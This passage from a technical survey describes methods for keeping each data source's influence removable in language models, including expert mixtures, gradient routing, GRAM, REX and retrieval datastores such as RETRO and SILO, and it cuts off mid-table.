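Shi and colleagues removed the news expert and tested the rest of the model. The news-writing score fell and the other scores hardly changed, so the other parts don't depend much on the news expert. But the news-writing test is weak evidence of whether the model has lost what the news articles reported. It gave the model the first 32 tokens of an article and had another language model grade the continuation for journalistic quality, coherence and fluency, so a model could do well by inventing a plausible story. The public model scored 76.0 without any news expert, compared with 80.7 for the full combination.

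If the operator does no further training after merging, deleting an owner's expert and router row removes all influence of that owner's data from the model. This is because the public model was trained without closed data, and each expert and router row depends only on the public model and one owner's data.

The optional router tuning is the exception described earlier, because it may leave a trace of the newspaper's archive in the router's other rows. Shi and colleagues don't report this effect. It is an inference from the procedure, and nobody has measured the trace. The trace is unlikely to contain any article, because the tuning uses only public documents and the router rows hold only about a million of the eight-expert model's 37 billion parameters.

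The company can avoid the trace by skipping the tuning, which lowers the average slightly, from 52.4 to 51.3. It can also repeat the tuning without the newspaper's selection, which takes 5 billion tokens of training, a tenth of what each expert needs. Repeating the tuning is practical when a source is withdrawn permanently, but not for selective use, since every combination of sources would need its own tuning run.

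Exact removal doesn't protect the data while the expert is in use, as the extraction test described earlier showed. The extraction rates in that test, at most 1.6%, probably overstate the risk for other sources. Shi and colleagues chose the mathematics data because it was small enough for its expert to train on it three times, while the other experts trained on theirs once. To check that the attack worked, they also ran it on a model deliberately trained 100 times on a small dataset, and extracted 60% of the documents.

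The router row can also reveal something about a source. *MetaMoE* (2026) objects that FlexOlmo's rows start as the plain average of vectors from private documents, so anyone who receives such a row learns that average. MetaMoE's method mixes in vectors from public documents, so an outsider who doesn't know the number of private documents can't recover the private average. The objection is weaker for the rows that data owners using FlexOlmo actually share, because each owner trains its row further first. An average over 1,000 documents also reveals more about a source's subject than about any one document, though this protection is weaker for a small source.

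### Experts that drift, shrink or share

Freezing the public expert doesn't entirely prevent the private ones from drifting. Singha, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *DISTMOE*, studied this in models that answer questions about images. The weights that the router gives to the experts add up to 1, so a layer's output can be written as

output = h_pub + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + … + αₙΔₙ

where h_pub is the public expert's output, αᵢ the router's weight for private expert i, and Δᵢ the difference between that expert's output and the public one. Suppose the hospital's and the newspaper's experts both receive a weight of 0.25, but their differences have lengths 1 and 4. The newspaper then shifts the output four times as far as the hospital, although the router treated them equally. Nothing in FlexOlmo's training keeps these lengths comparable.

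DistMoE adds a calibration stage. Each owner freezes its expert, puts a small linear layer after it, and trains this layer and the router on a mix of public data and its own data. A term in the loss pushes all owners' differences towards the same distribution. In a test with five datasets as owners, the largest differences were about 1.58 times the smallest before calibration and 1.02 times afterwards. Most of this improvement came from the linear layers, and the loss term added little. On five sets of image questions, DistMoE beat FlexOlmo's method by up to about one point with the small language model Qwen-1.8B and by up to 5.5 points with Phi-2.7B.

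Removing experts from DistMoE had mixed effects. Without the expert trained on GQA, a set of questions about scenes, accuracy on GQA fell from 55.35% to 43.37%. Without the expert trained on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures, accuracy on TextVQA rose from 42.66% to 45.19%. The public model scored only 17.72% on TextVQA, so the other owners' experts must have supplied most of the skill. A drop in performance is therefore an unreliable sign that a source has been removed.

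DistMoE's calibration also combines the owners' contributions in one place, the public router row. Each owner trains its own copy of this row, and the operator averages the copies, so the average must be recomputed when an owner leaves. Singha and colleagues tested another version that sets the public score to zero and gives each private expert its score relative to the public one. This version is better suited to exact removal because no row combines contributions from several owners. It scored 1.7 points higher on one test and 0.5 points lower on another.

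Full-size experts also take up a lot of memory, because each one adds more than 4 billion parameters to FlexOlmo. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) compressed six of the published FlexOlmo experts without retraining them. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the public expert's weights from the private expert's to get a task vector, then kept only the r strongest independent directions of that difference. The resulting rank-r matrix takes far fewer numbers to store. With a different rank for each expert, the combined model had 10.75 billion parameters instead of 33.27 billion, and its average score rose from 45.46 to 47.18.

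The improvement may be partly luck, since Pirchert and colleagues chose the ranks using the experts' scores on the same benchmarks. But even an unchanged score at a third of the size would show that much of what the full experts store isn't needed for these tests. The experts needed higher ranks for reasoning tests than for knowledge tests. The benchmarks don't test the particular contents of each source, so compression might still discard rare facts learned from a newspaper.

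Other work from the FlexOlmo group separates the parts less strictly. Morrison and colleagues found that FlexOlmo's frozen attention works poorly when experts must learn new behaviour, such as following instructions or using tools, instead of new knowledge. Their method, BAR, also lets each expert's owner train the shared layers in the last stage. The operator then averages the owners' versions of those layers and trains the router on examples from all four domains. BAR scored 49.1, compared with 50.5 for retraining on everything. Adding a safety expert raised the safety score from 74.9 to 94.0 and left the mathematics score almost unchanged.

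BAR is convenient for a developer who wants to upgrade one skill at a time, but it separates sources less cleanly. The averaged layers contain contributions from several experts, and training the router requires examples from every domain. To remove a source exactly, the developer would have to average the layers again without that source's expert and retrain the router.

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained a mixture of experts on combined data instead of assigning data to experts in advance. For each document, the router selects a limited pool of experts, and all the document's tokens must use experts from that pool. Groups of experts for subjects such as mathematics or code then form without any labels. When the researchers kept only the most relevant quarter of the experts for a subject, accuracy fell by about one percentage point, compared with 10 points for an ordinary mixture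 of experts.

Wang and colleagues argue that fixed domains are ambiguous, hard to label and bad for performance. The first two objections don't apply to sources, because the company knows who supplied each document. The third does. FlexOlmo scored 3.7 points lower than a pooled model with the same data, which may be one measure of the harm to performance. But EMO can't replace a split by source, because its groups follow subjects, like the memory blocks of Pouransari and colleagues, and every document can influence the router and the always-active expert.

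### How many sources have been tried

FlexOlmo had the most separately trained parts of these language-model experiments, combining seven closed sets with public data. FlexMoRE used six of the seven, DistMoE five and BAR four. Voting methods have used 20 models or even more than a thousand, but those models were trained on random portions of one dataset and chose among fixed labels.

Two rival newspapers would be a harder test for a router than these sets, which differed in subject or type of question. The newspapers' router rows would start out nearly the same because the averages of their documents would be nearly the same. Shi and colleagues found that similar rows make experts harder to merge, although their rows were similar because they started at random. With 20 newspapers and four active experts, the router might pick experts trained on four newspapers that had never reported the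 event in question. No published experiment with these methods has tested such a case.

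## Steering each source's updates into its own parameters

A company that holds all its sources in one place doesn't have to train the parts on separate machines. It can train one network on everything and use its record of where each sample came from to control which weights that sample changes. This is *gradient routing*. Applied to the training step described at the start, it multiplies each sample's gradient by a mask:

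new weight = old weight − η × (m₁g₁ + m₂g₂ + … + mₙgₙ) / n

Here mᵢ is 1 if sample i may change this weight and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, the gradients were −0.2 (hospital), +0.5 (newspaper) and −0.6 (web). If the weight belongs to the shared part and the mask blocks the newspaper's gradient, the average becomes −0.27, and the weight moves from 0.500 to 0.527 instead of 0.510. The newspaper's sample changes only the weights set aside for the newspaper.

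### Masks on the backward pass

The method comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. Training computes gradients backwards, starting from the loss, and each layer passes a signal to the layer before it. They placed the mask on that signal, at chosen activations. If a is an activation, the network uses

mask × a + (1 − mask) × stop(a)

in its place, where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The two terms always add up to a, so the mask leaves the network's predictions alone and affects only what it learns from them. The mask can take any value, but most of the experiments used 0 and 1.

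In the simplest experiment, an autoencoder compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstructed the pictures from them. Cloud and colleagues trained it on all ten digits, but let the digits 0 to 4 send gradients through only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 through only the last 16. A penalty on the size of the numbers discouraged the network from using the half it didn't need. To test the division, they trained a new decoder on each half alone. The decoder for the 5 to 9 half reconstructed those digits well, but produced nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. An ordinary autoencoder would not divide this way. One trained on only five of the digits can reconstruct the other five with little error, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes.

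A language model was harder to divide. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed the updates from 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 feedforward neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss on virology texts by 1.69, but it raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and retrained it on two virology documents to see how easily the knowledge would return. After that, the loss on virology was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. The deleted neurons had therefore held some virology knowledge, but the rest of the model also depended on them. This looks like the co-adaptation that Ghosal and colleagues found when they masked gradients for repeated stories.

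### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, added a rule that addresses this dependence. Their method, *selective gradient masking*, sets aside some of the attention heads and feedforward neurons in every layer and treats three kinds of training text differently:

| Training text | Set-aside part during prediction | Weights that the text updates |
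|---|---|---|
| Labelled as knowledge to remove | On | Only the set-aside part |
| Labelled as other text | Off | Everything else |
| Unlabelled | On | All weights |

The second row trains the rest of the network to work without the set-aside part. After training, the engineer sets that part to zero.

Shilov and colleagues also moved the mask from the activations to the weights, because masking activations causes two problems. In a simple feedforward block, W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · x), a mask that blocks the gradient at an ordinary neuron's activation stops updates to the weights in W₁ that lead into the neuron. But if the network is training on a newspaper article, the article still changes the ordinary weights in W₂ that lead out of the neuron, because their gradient depends only on the neuron's activation and the signal from later layers, and the mask blocks neither. The mask also cuts off the signal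 that earlier layers would have received through the neuron, so the set-aside weights in those layers learn from a distorted gradient. Selective gradient masking avoids both problems by computing every gradient as usual and setting those of the ordinary weights to zero just before the update.

The difference was large when the researchers tried to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. By the end of training, the version with masked activations had only matched the losses that a model trained on filtered data reached 20% of the way through. A version that masked only some of the weights, much like memorization sinks, did better on general subjects but separated biology less well than full masking.

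In a smaller test, the researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feedforward neurons for Spanish. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabeled, deleting those parts left the model almost as bad at Spanish as a model trained with all the Spanish filtered out. Its English suffered slightly, matching that of a model about 80% of the way through training with 99% of the Spanish filtered out.

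The Wikipedia model had 254 million parameters, and biology articles made up 3.7% of its text. The researchers compared masking with a weak filter, which discards the biology articles before training, and a strict filter, which also discards medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They expressed each result as a compute penalty, meaning the share of its training that an unfiltered model could have skipped and still reached the same loss:

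| Test text | Masking, after deletion | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General subjects | 5% | −10% | −15% |

A high penalty on biology is the aim. The filtered models have negative penalties on general subjects because they were trained with the same amount of computation on fewer subjects. Masking removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects, which is a good result for a developer worried about dangerous biology. The result is worse by the reference-model test, because if a source had withdrawn the biology articles, the reference would be close to the weakly filtered model, which lost far less in medicine and chemistry than the masked model did.

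### How unlabelled text ends up in the set-aside part

Masking can remove more than filtering because of *absorption*, an effect that Cloud and colleagues noticed in their first experiments. They routed only the token "California" to one coordinate of a language model's running vector. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate also included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento".

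They propose that labelled text creates useful features in the set-aside part, and that these features are also active on similar unlabelled text, where they improve the predictions. That would leave the other weights little error to correct, so they wouldn't learn the same features.

The earlier example of a network with output s + m illustrates the effect. The general weight s and the newspaper's weight m both start at zero, and the correct output for the newspaper's articles is 3. Half of the articles have lost their labels. A labelled article changes only m, while an unlabelled one changes both weights equally. With small training steps, m therefore moves twice as far as s, and training stops at m = 2 and s = 1. Deleting m leaves an output of 1. If a company instead filtered out the labelled articles and trained on the rest as ordinary text, s would reach 3, given enough articles.

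Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in the bilingual model. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without labels. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. With a filter, all 144 million tokens would have had their full effect. This percentage, the leakage, stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the labels were missing, and it was higher in smaller models.

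Gradients from a model of the same kind support part of the explanation. Relative to their size, the set-aside weights received much larger updates from Spanish text than from English, even without a mask. But the ordinary weights received updates of similar size from both languages. Shilov and colleagues suspect the direction of the updates also matters.

Absorption requires the set-aside part to be active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues found no absorption in a rival design that sends each text to one of two separate experts, because the unlabelled text trained only the ordinary expert. The bilingual test removed labels at random, but real classifiers probably miss the most unusual texts, which may resemble the labelled ones less and so be harder to absorb.

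Absorption is useful for removing a topic but harmful for removing a source. Suppose a web page and the newspaper both report an election result, and the model trains on the web page while the newspaper's part is active. The newspaper's part already supplies the result, so the shared part learns less of it from the page. If the newspaper withdraws and its part is removed, the model loses a fact that the web still supports. This may partly explain the heavy loss in medicine and chemistry on Wikipedia.

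A company that divides its model by source can avoid the error because it knows who supplied every document. It can train on all web pages with the newspaper's part of the model turned off. Missing labels are much less of a problem for sources than for topics, where someone has to judge what each document is about.

### GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several removable parts in one model. The work is a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, and the method's name, GRAM, is short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer has an ordinary feedforward block, the core, and one small added module for each category of knowledge:

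output = core(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + m_N E_N(x)

Here Eᵢ is module i, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. In GRAM, the text's label determines which module is selected during training, and the operator selects the modules during use, whereas a mixture of experts uses a learned router.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module are both on. The module learns from every batch, while the core and the other shared weights learn from only some (half, in the main experiment). Freezing the shared weights less often makes the model better at virology with the module on, but separates the knowledge less completely. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, simplifies this by describing these weights as frozen whenever the model learns from virology text. On general text, the core learns from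 every batch, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes on and learning too (in a fifth of batches, in the main experiment). This prepares the core to work with or without modules.

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with separate models trained on filtered data. They measured each model's performance by its *compute ratio*, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss as the model being measured. An ordinary model trained on all the data scores 1 by definition.

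In a small test on children's stories, four of 48 topics had modules. With a topic's module on, GRAM averaged 0.95 on that topic, compared with 0.96 for filtered models. On the core topics, GRAM scored 0.94 and the filtered models 0.96. On one removed topic, GRAM scored 0.61, while a model that had never trained on it scored 0.65. A further test used different proportions of data and increased the number of modules from 4 to 20. The score on core topics stayed at about 0.88, and scores on removed topics remained well below those on retained ones, although removal became slightly less complete.

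The main experiment trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers. Four domains, each with about 40 million tokens of data, had modules: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. With the modules off, GRAM was about as bad at these domains as models that hadn't been trained on them, and it performed about the same on general text as a model trained on everything.

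One training run produces a model whose four modules can be switched on or off in sixteen combinations. Filtering would require a separate model for each. The main comparison covered five combinations: the core alone and the core with each single module. Roland and colleagues also switched on all four modules together, a combination that never occurred in training, and virology performance was the same as with the virology module alone.

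The main alternative tested was LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Roland and colleagues first trained a model on general text only, then froze it and trained one set of matrices for each domain. In the main comparison, LoRA did about as well as GRAM, so training all the parts together in one network brought no clear advantage when every text had a label and only one part was on. This matters for a split by source because the LoRA parts meet the condition of independent training. Each one learns from general text and a single domain, so its owner could train it alone, as in FlexOlmo.

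GRAM did better in two other tests. In the first, performance with LoRA generally fell when more than one set of matrices was on, whereas GRAM's modules combined without loss. Roland and colleagues say they don't yet have a clear explanation. The second test removed the labels from half of the training data. GRAM trained on the unlabelled texts with every module on, while filtering and LoRA treated them as general. After deletion, GRAM's average score on the removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for each of the other methods (lower is better). Roland and colleagues attribute this to absorption, so the advantage matters less when splitting by source, because the company has those labels.

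The researchers trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters to see how size affects the separation. GRAM remained close to filtering at every size. As the models grew, those without cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp fell further behind models trained on everything. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on such texts mainly by learning general language, while larger ones learn more domain-specific knowledge. If so, source-specific knowledge may become easier to separate in larger models. In a post about the work, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues note that a larger model is still better at a removed subject in absolute terms than a smaller one. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's virology score with the module on was unexpectedly high, which they attribute to its settings.

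With one domain's module on, GRAM did better on that domain than a filtered model trained on the same domain. Roland and colleagues think knowledge from the other domains may have helped through the shared weights. By the reference-model test, such help would be a failure of removal, because the other domains' modules were off and the filtered model had never seen their data. But LoRA also beat filtering, although none of its parts had been exposed to the other domains' data, so at least part of GRAM's gain probably has another cause.

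Anthropic calls the results preliminary. It has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. All the comparisons measured loss on text rather than performance on practical tasks, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would remain after a model is later trained to follow instructions.

### Moving knowledge that a model already holds

All these methods train the network from the start. A company with a finished model would prefer to move the newspaper's knowledge into a removable part afterwards. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, attempted this with hazardous knowledge in three open mixture-of-experts models. Their method, REX, has five steps:

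1. In each layer, find the eight experts whose use increases most on hazardous text compared with general text.
2. Add copies of these experts as new, removable ones, and scale down the originals to weaken what they hold.
3. Continue training. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the old ones, with the new ones off. Both kinds of text train the router, and two extra loss terms teach it to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them. Attention and the other shared weights stay frozen.
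4. Delete the new experts.
5. Clean up what remains with an unlearning method that pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a random direction.

Jin and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, on which guessing scores 25%:

| Model | Original | New experts deleted | Cleanup alone | Deletion and cleanup | New experts put back after cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
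| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 62.9% | 41.6% | 32.4% | 80.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 33.3% | 29.6% | 61.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 33.6% | 71.0% |

After deletion without cleanup, the models still had most of the knowledge, keeping 65% to 84% of their original advantage over guessing. Cleanup accounted for 60% to 81% of the total fall in accuracy. It is the same general kind of unlearning method as those for pooled models.

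When Jin and colleagues put the new experts back into the cleaned Qwen model, its accuracy rose from 32.4% to 80.8%. In another test on Intern-S2, they deleted the same number of original experts at random, and its accuracy hardly changed. The new experts therefore hold much of what the model needs to answer these questions. Before the cleanup, the old weights also held enough to answer many of them, so REX had copied much of the knowledge rather than moved it.

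The masks can't do more than this by themselves, because they only control where new updates go. Jin and colleagues rely on the old experts gradually forgetting hazardous knowledge while training on general text, but this forgetting was incomplete. The frozen weights, including attention, weren't updated, so they kept whatever they had stored. On Intern-S2, accuracy after deletion was 68.4% with gradient masking alone and still 64.3% with the full procedure.

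REX also requires hazardous text for training, so the company would need the newspaper's archive to move the newspaper's knowledge. It would have to move that knowledge before the newspaper withdraws and the company deletes its copy of the archive.

In tests of selective gradient masking, GRAM and REX, removed knowledge was harder to restore by fine-tuning than it was with methods that train a model on all the data together and only afterwards unlearn part of it.

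### One expert for each record

*RAPTOR* (Dm, Le-Duc and colleagues, 2026) restricts updates for privacy rather than removal. It fine-tunes mixture-of-experts models with differential privacy, which clips each record's gradient and adds noise. In an ordinary mixture of experts, one record can change several experts, and experts that see few records receive as much noise as those that see many.

RAPTOR assigns each record to a single "owner", an expert in one chosen layer. It picks the expert that the frozen router weights most heavily in total across the record's tokens. The other experts still take part in the prediction, but within that layer only the owner learns from the record.

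This lowers the total privacy bound. Suppose each of eight experts trains with a bound of ε = 1. If a record could change all eight, the simplest calculation adds the bounds to get 8, but if it can change only one, the total stays at 1. On four language tasks, RAPTOR scored up to 3.24 percentage points higher than standard methods for private training.

In RAPTOR, a record's owner is the expert that the router selects based on content, so records from the newspaper and the hospital may have the same owner. The proof only requires a fixed rule that assigns each record to one expert, so the rule could assign records by source instead. Even then, deleting the newspaper's expert would not remove all of the newspaper's influence, because every record also updates the shared weights. The privacy guarantee limits what those weights can reveal about any single record, but the limit is much weaker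 for all the records in an archive together. The method also covers only one layer at a time.

### What separation costs

These experiments show that sources don't have to mix the way they do in ordinary training. The autoencoder represented two groups of digits in separate halves of its 32 dimensions, which they would normally share. But each group then had only 16 dimensions, and the bound on overlap implies that many features must overlap more with one another in a smaller space.

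In GRAM and selective gradient masking, each module has its own neurons but adds their output to the same running vector as the core and the other modules. The newspaper's features can therefore still overlap with the hospital's through superposition when both modules are on. Removing the newspaper's module still works because it deletes the weights that write the newspaper's features, like deleting one column of W in the earlier example. Training on other text with that module off also gives the remaining features a chance to settle into an arrangement that works without it.

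GRAM's virology score stayed the same with all four modules on, which suggests that these domains interfered little with each other. But that score is an average over ordinary virology text, so errors on rare questions that combine virology with nuclear physics would barely affect it. No test included such questions, so we don't know whether the modules are useful together on questions that need both.

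Separating sources also adds parameters. Each GRAM module has a tenth as many neurons as the core. In the 800-million-parameter model, that added 49.2 million parameters per domain, more than the number of tokens in the domain's text. At this rate, twenty sources would triple the size of the feedforward layers, although modules that are switched off need no computation.

If the set-aside part is too small, the model learns that source poorly. In the Wikipedia model, biology had 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feedforward neurons per layer. With this part on, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model 15% of the way through training. For a hospital that wants to use a model with its own records switched on, this 85% penalty would matter more than the 5% penalty on general subjects. Shilov and colleagues improved the result considerably by letting biology text update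 some of the shared weights, and deleting the biology part still removed that knowledge effectively.

### From topics to owners

Most of these experiments divided knowledge by topic, language or type of digit. *LACUNA* (2026) comes closest to dividing it by owner. It splits personal records into six groups, and each group updates only its own set of weights, with no overlap between the sets. The groups all contain the same kind of record, so differences in topic can't explain the separation. The aim is to let researchers know which weights store each record, so they can check whether unlearning methods change the right ones.

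Joint training doesn't meet the condition of independent training, because one operator needs all the data at once. It could still provide removal by construction if the masks were strict enough. Suppose the newspaper's articles change only the newspaper's part, and every other text trains with that part off. Nothing outside the newspaper's part then depends on what the articles contain, so deleting the part leaves what training without them would have produced. (Optimisers that keep a memory of past gradients would need a separate memory for each part, as in GRAM.)

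The language model experiments were less strict. In the Wikipedia experiment, the biology part was on for 90% of the training text on other subjects, and in GRAM, half of the virology batches updated the shared weights. In both cases, the evidence that knowledge was removed comes from tests.

Strict masks would also rule out absorption, and the shared part would never train with the source parts on. The company would have little reason to train the parts together. It could finish the shared part first and let each owner train a source part alone, as with LoRA and FlexOlmo, so no owner would have to hand over data.

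## Keeping source knowledge outside the weights

The company could also leave the newspaper's archive out of training. It would keep the articles as records in a searchable *datastore*, and the network would look up relevant records while writing an answer. If the newspaper withdrew, the company would delete those records. It would not need to change the weights, provided they had never been trained on the archive. In several well-known retrieval systems, however, the weights had also been trained on text in the datastore.

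### Nearest-neighbour language models

In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) built a datastore with one record for every token in a collection of text. They ran a trained language model over the collection once and, at each position, saved the activation vector the model computed from the preceding text as the key and the next token as the value.

To continue a new text x, the model computes the same kind of vector, f(x), and retrieves the records with the nearest keys. Each record votes for its own value, and nearer records count for more:

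p_kNN(y) ∝ sum of exp(−d(kᵢ, f(x))) over the retrieved records whose value is y

Here kᵢ is the key of record i and d is the squared distance between two vectors. The system then mixes this prediction with the model's own:

p(y) = λ × p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ) × p_LM(y)

Suppose a text breaks off just before the name of the faulty pacemaker's manufacturer, and the search returns three records. Two come from the newspaper, have the right name as their value, and lie at distance 1. The third comes from a web page, has a different name, and lies at distance 2. The votes are 0.37, 0.37 and 0.14, so p_kNN for the right name is 0.84. If the model alone gives that name a probability of 0.02 and λ is 0.25, the mixture gives it 0.23. If the company deletes the newspaper's records and no other record has the name, the probability falls to 0.015.

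Khandelwal and colleagues measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59 on new articles, compared with 15.17 for one trained on 3 billion tokens. Giving the first model a datastore of the 3 billion tokens instead lowered its perplexity to 13.73, so looking the text up worked better than training on it.

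The datastore was a weaker substitute for training when its text differed from the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books. Adding a datastore of books lowered this to 20.47, but a model trained on books reached 11.89. The datastore helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts.

### RETRO and the comparison with GPT-3

A nearest-neighbour datastore changes only the final probabilities, so the network never processes the retrieved text. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, built a model called RETRO that does process it:

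1. The developers cut the database into chunks of 64 tokens. BERT, a separate language model whose weights stay fixed, computes a key for each chunk.
2. RETRO also works through its input in chunks of 64 tokens. For each one, it finds the database chunks with the nearest keys and fetches them along with the 64 tokens that follow each.
3. A small transformer, the encoder, turns the retrieved tokens into vectors y₁, y₂ and so on.
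4. In every third layer from the sixth onwards, *cross-attention* adds information from these vectors to the running vector h of the text in progress:

new h = h + a₁Vy₁ + a₂Vy₂ + …

V is a learned matrix. The weights aⱼ add up to 1 and are larger for retrieved tokens that match h better. Storing chunks instead of single tokens also saves space. Borgeaud and colleagues calculate that a nearest-neighbour datastore for Wikipedia's 4 billion tokens takes 15 terabytes, while RETRO's takes 215 gigabytes. This saving let them use a database of 1.75 trillion tokens.

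OpenMined cites RETRO as evidence that a system can preserve attribution without losing performance, because RETRO "matches" GPT-3 with 7.5 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Trask and Strahm also cite its "GPT-3 level performance". The RETRO paper's abstract supports this wording, reporting performance comparable to GPT-3's on the Pile, a large collection of varied text.

The body of the paper, however, contains no direct comparison with GPT-3. Borgeaud and colleagues left GPT-3 out because Jurassic-1 and Gopher had already beaten it on almost every part of the Pile. RETRO predicted text better than both of these models on most parts. It therefore probably predicts Pile text about as well as GPT-3, but this is weak evidence of how well it reasons or follows instructions. On mathematics problems and technical chat logs, RETRO did no better than an ordinary model of its size and worse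 than Jurassic-1.

Some of the test text was also in the database, and RETRO benefited from this overlap more than ordinary models did. The overlap doesn't explain the whole gain, because retrieval still helped on passages that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with their nearest match.

The more serious problem for a split by source is that Borgeaud and colleagues took the training text and the database from the same collection, MassiveText. With retrieval switched off, RETRO predicted text nearly as well as an ordinary transformer of similar size, so its weights had evidently learned from MassiveText much as an ordinary model's would. If a newspaper in the collection withdrew, deleting its chunks from the database would stop RETRO from retrieving the articles but would not remove what the weights had learned from them. Borgeaud and colleagues suggest training with differential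 privacy to keep private information out of the weights, but they didn't do so themselves.

RETRO therefore shows that a database can replace many parameters, but not that a network can keep each source's knowledge apart. In another experiment in the paper, more useful for that purpose, the researchers froze an ordinary model and trained only the added cross-attention and encoder, using 3% as many text sequences as the original training. The resulting model performed nearly as well as a RETRO model trained from scratch. A company could add retrieval in the same way to a model trained only on public data.

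### SILO: separate data for the weights and the datastore

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on public-domain text and material under permissive software licences, and put restricted text only in a separate datastore. The training text was unbalanced, with 59% code and 27% legal documents.

Pythia is a model of similar size to SILO, trained with similar computation on the Pile, most of which is restricted text. Without a datastore, SILO did about as well as Pythia on the kinds of text SILO had trained on. Its perplexity was 5.7 on court documents, compared with Pythia's 5.6, and 12.5 on old books, compared with 13.1. It did much worse on other kinds of text.

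The researchers then tried two ways of using a datastore. One was the nearest-neighbour method. The other, retrieval in context, finds the most similar passage and places it in front of the user's text, so the model reads both. The table shows perplexity, for which lower is better:

| Test text | SILO, no datastore | Retrieval in context | Nearest neighbours | Pythia, no datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
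| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Recent books | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of eight kinds | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

The nearest-neighbour method closed 91% of the average gap to Pythia, and retrieval in context closed 27%. Min and colleagues explain that retrieval in context relies on the model's weights to use the passage, and the model had been trained on little text of that kind. The test also gave the model only one passage at a time, found by keyword search, so a better version of retrieval in context might close more of the gap.

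SILO had an advantage in this comparison because its datastore held text of the same kind as each test text, while Pythia had no datastore. Pythia also improved when given a datastore. To find the source of SILO's remaining errors, the researchers replaced parts of the system with Pythia's. Replacing the component that makes SILO's own predictions helped much more than replacing the component that computes the datastore's keys, so most of the remaining gap came from what was missing from the weights.

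Min and colleagues also simulated the withdrawal of a source by removing the Harry Potter books from SILO's datastore. When SILO predicted each book with the other six in the datastore, its average perplexity was 12.9. With all the Harry Potter books removed, its predictions worsened and perplexity rose to 16.5, close to the 17.4 of SILO with no datastore at all. Because the weights had never trained on the datastore's text, deleting the books from the datastore was enough to remove them from the model.

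Deleting the newspaper's records can still leave a trace of them in the search index. To speed up the search, Khandelwal and colleagues sorted the keys into 4,096 clusters, whose centres they calculated from a million sampled keys. If some of those keys came from the newspaper, the centres would still reflect them and could affect which records the search finds. The company can avoid this by calculating the centres from public text or rebuilding the index. Tuning λ on the newspaper's text would leave a similar trace.

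Min and colleagues note that both retrieval methods make the model considerably slower, and that nothing in SILO prevents the model from copying restricted text while that text is in the datastore.

### Models trained to look facts up

SILO keeps restricted text out of the weights by not training on it. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) instead trained on the text but tried to stop the model from memorising its facts.

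They stored each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, birth date) → 15 August 1769. GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and the researchers used these to train a smaller model that marked the rest. They obtained 54.6 million facts from about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They inserted a database query into the training text wherever a fact occurred. The training loss covered the query but not the returned value, so the model learned to query Napoleon's birth date but was not directly trained to memorise it. In use, the model writes a query, the program adds the closest matching value to the text, and the model continues.

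Looking facts up also greatly reduces how much the weights have to store. *KARLA* (2026) cites an estimate that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the largest model that Zhao and colleagues trained, with 382 million parameters, could store about 14 bits for each of the 54.6 million facts, while specifying one date within a single century takes about 15 bits.

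Zhao and colleagues tested the factual accuracy of short biographies (FactScore) and the completion of statements with a missing fact (T-REx):

| Model | FactScore | T-REx |
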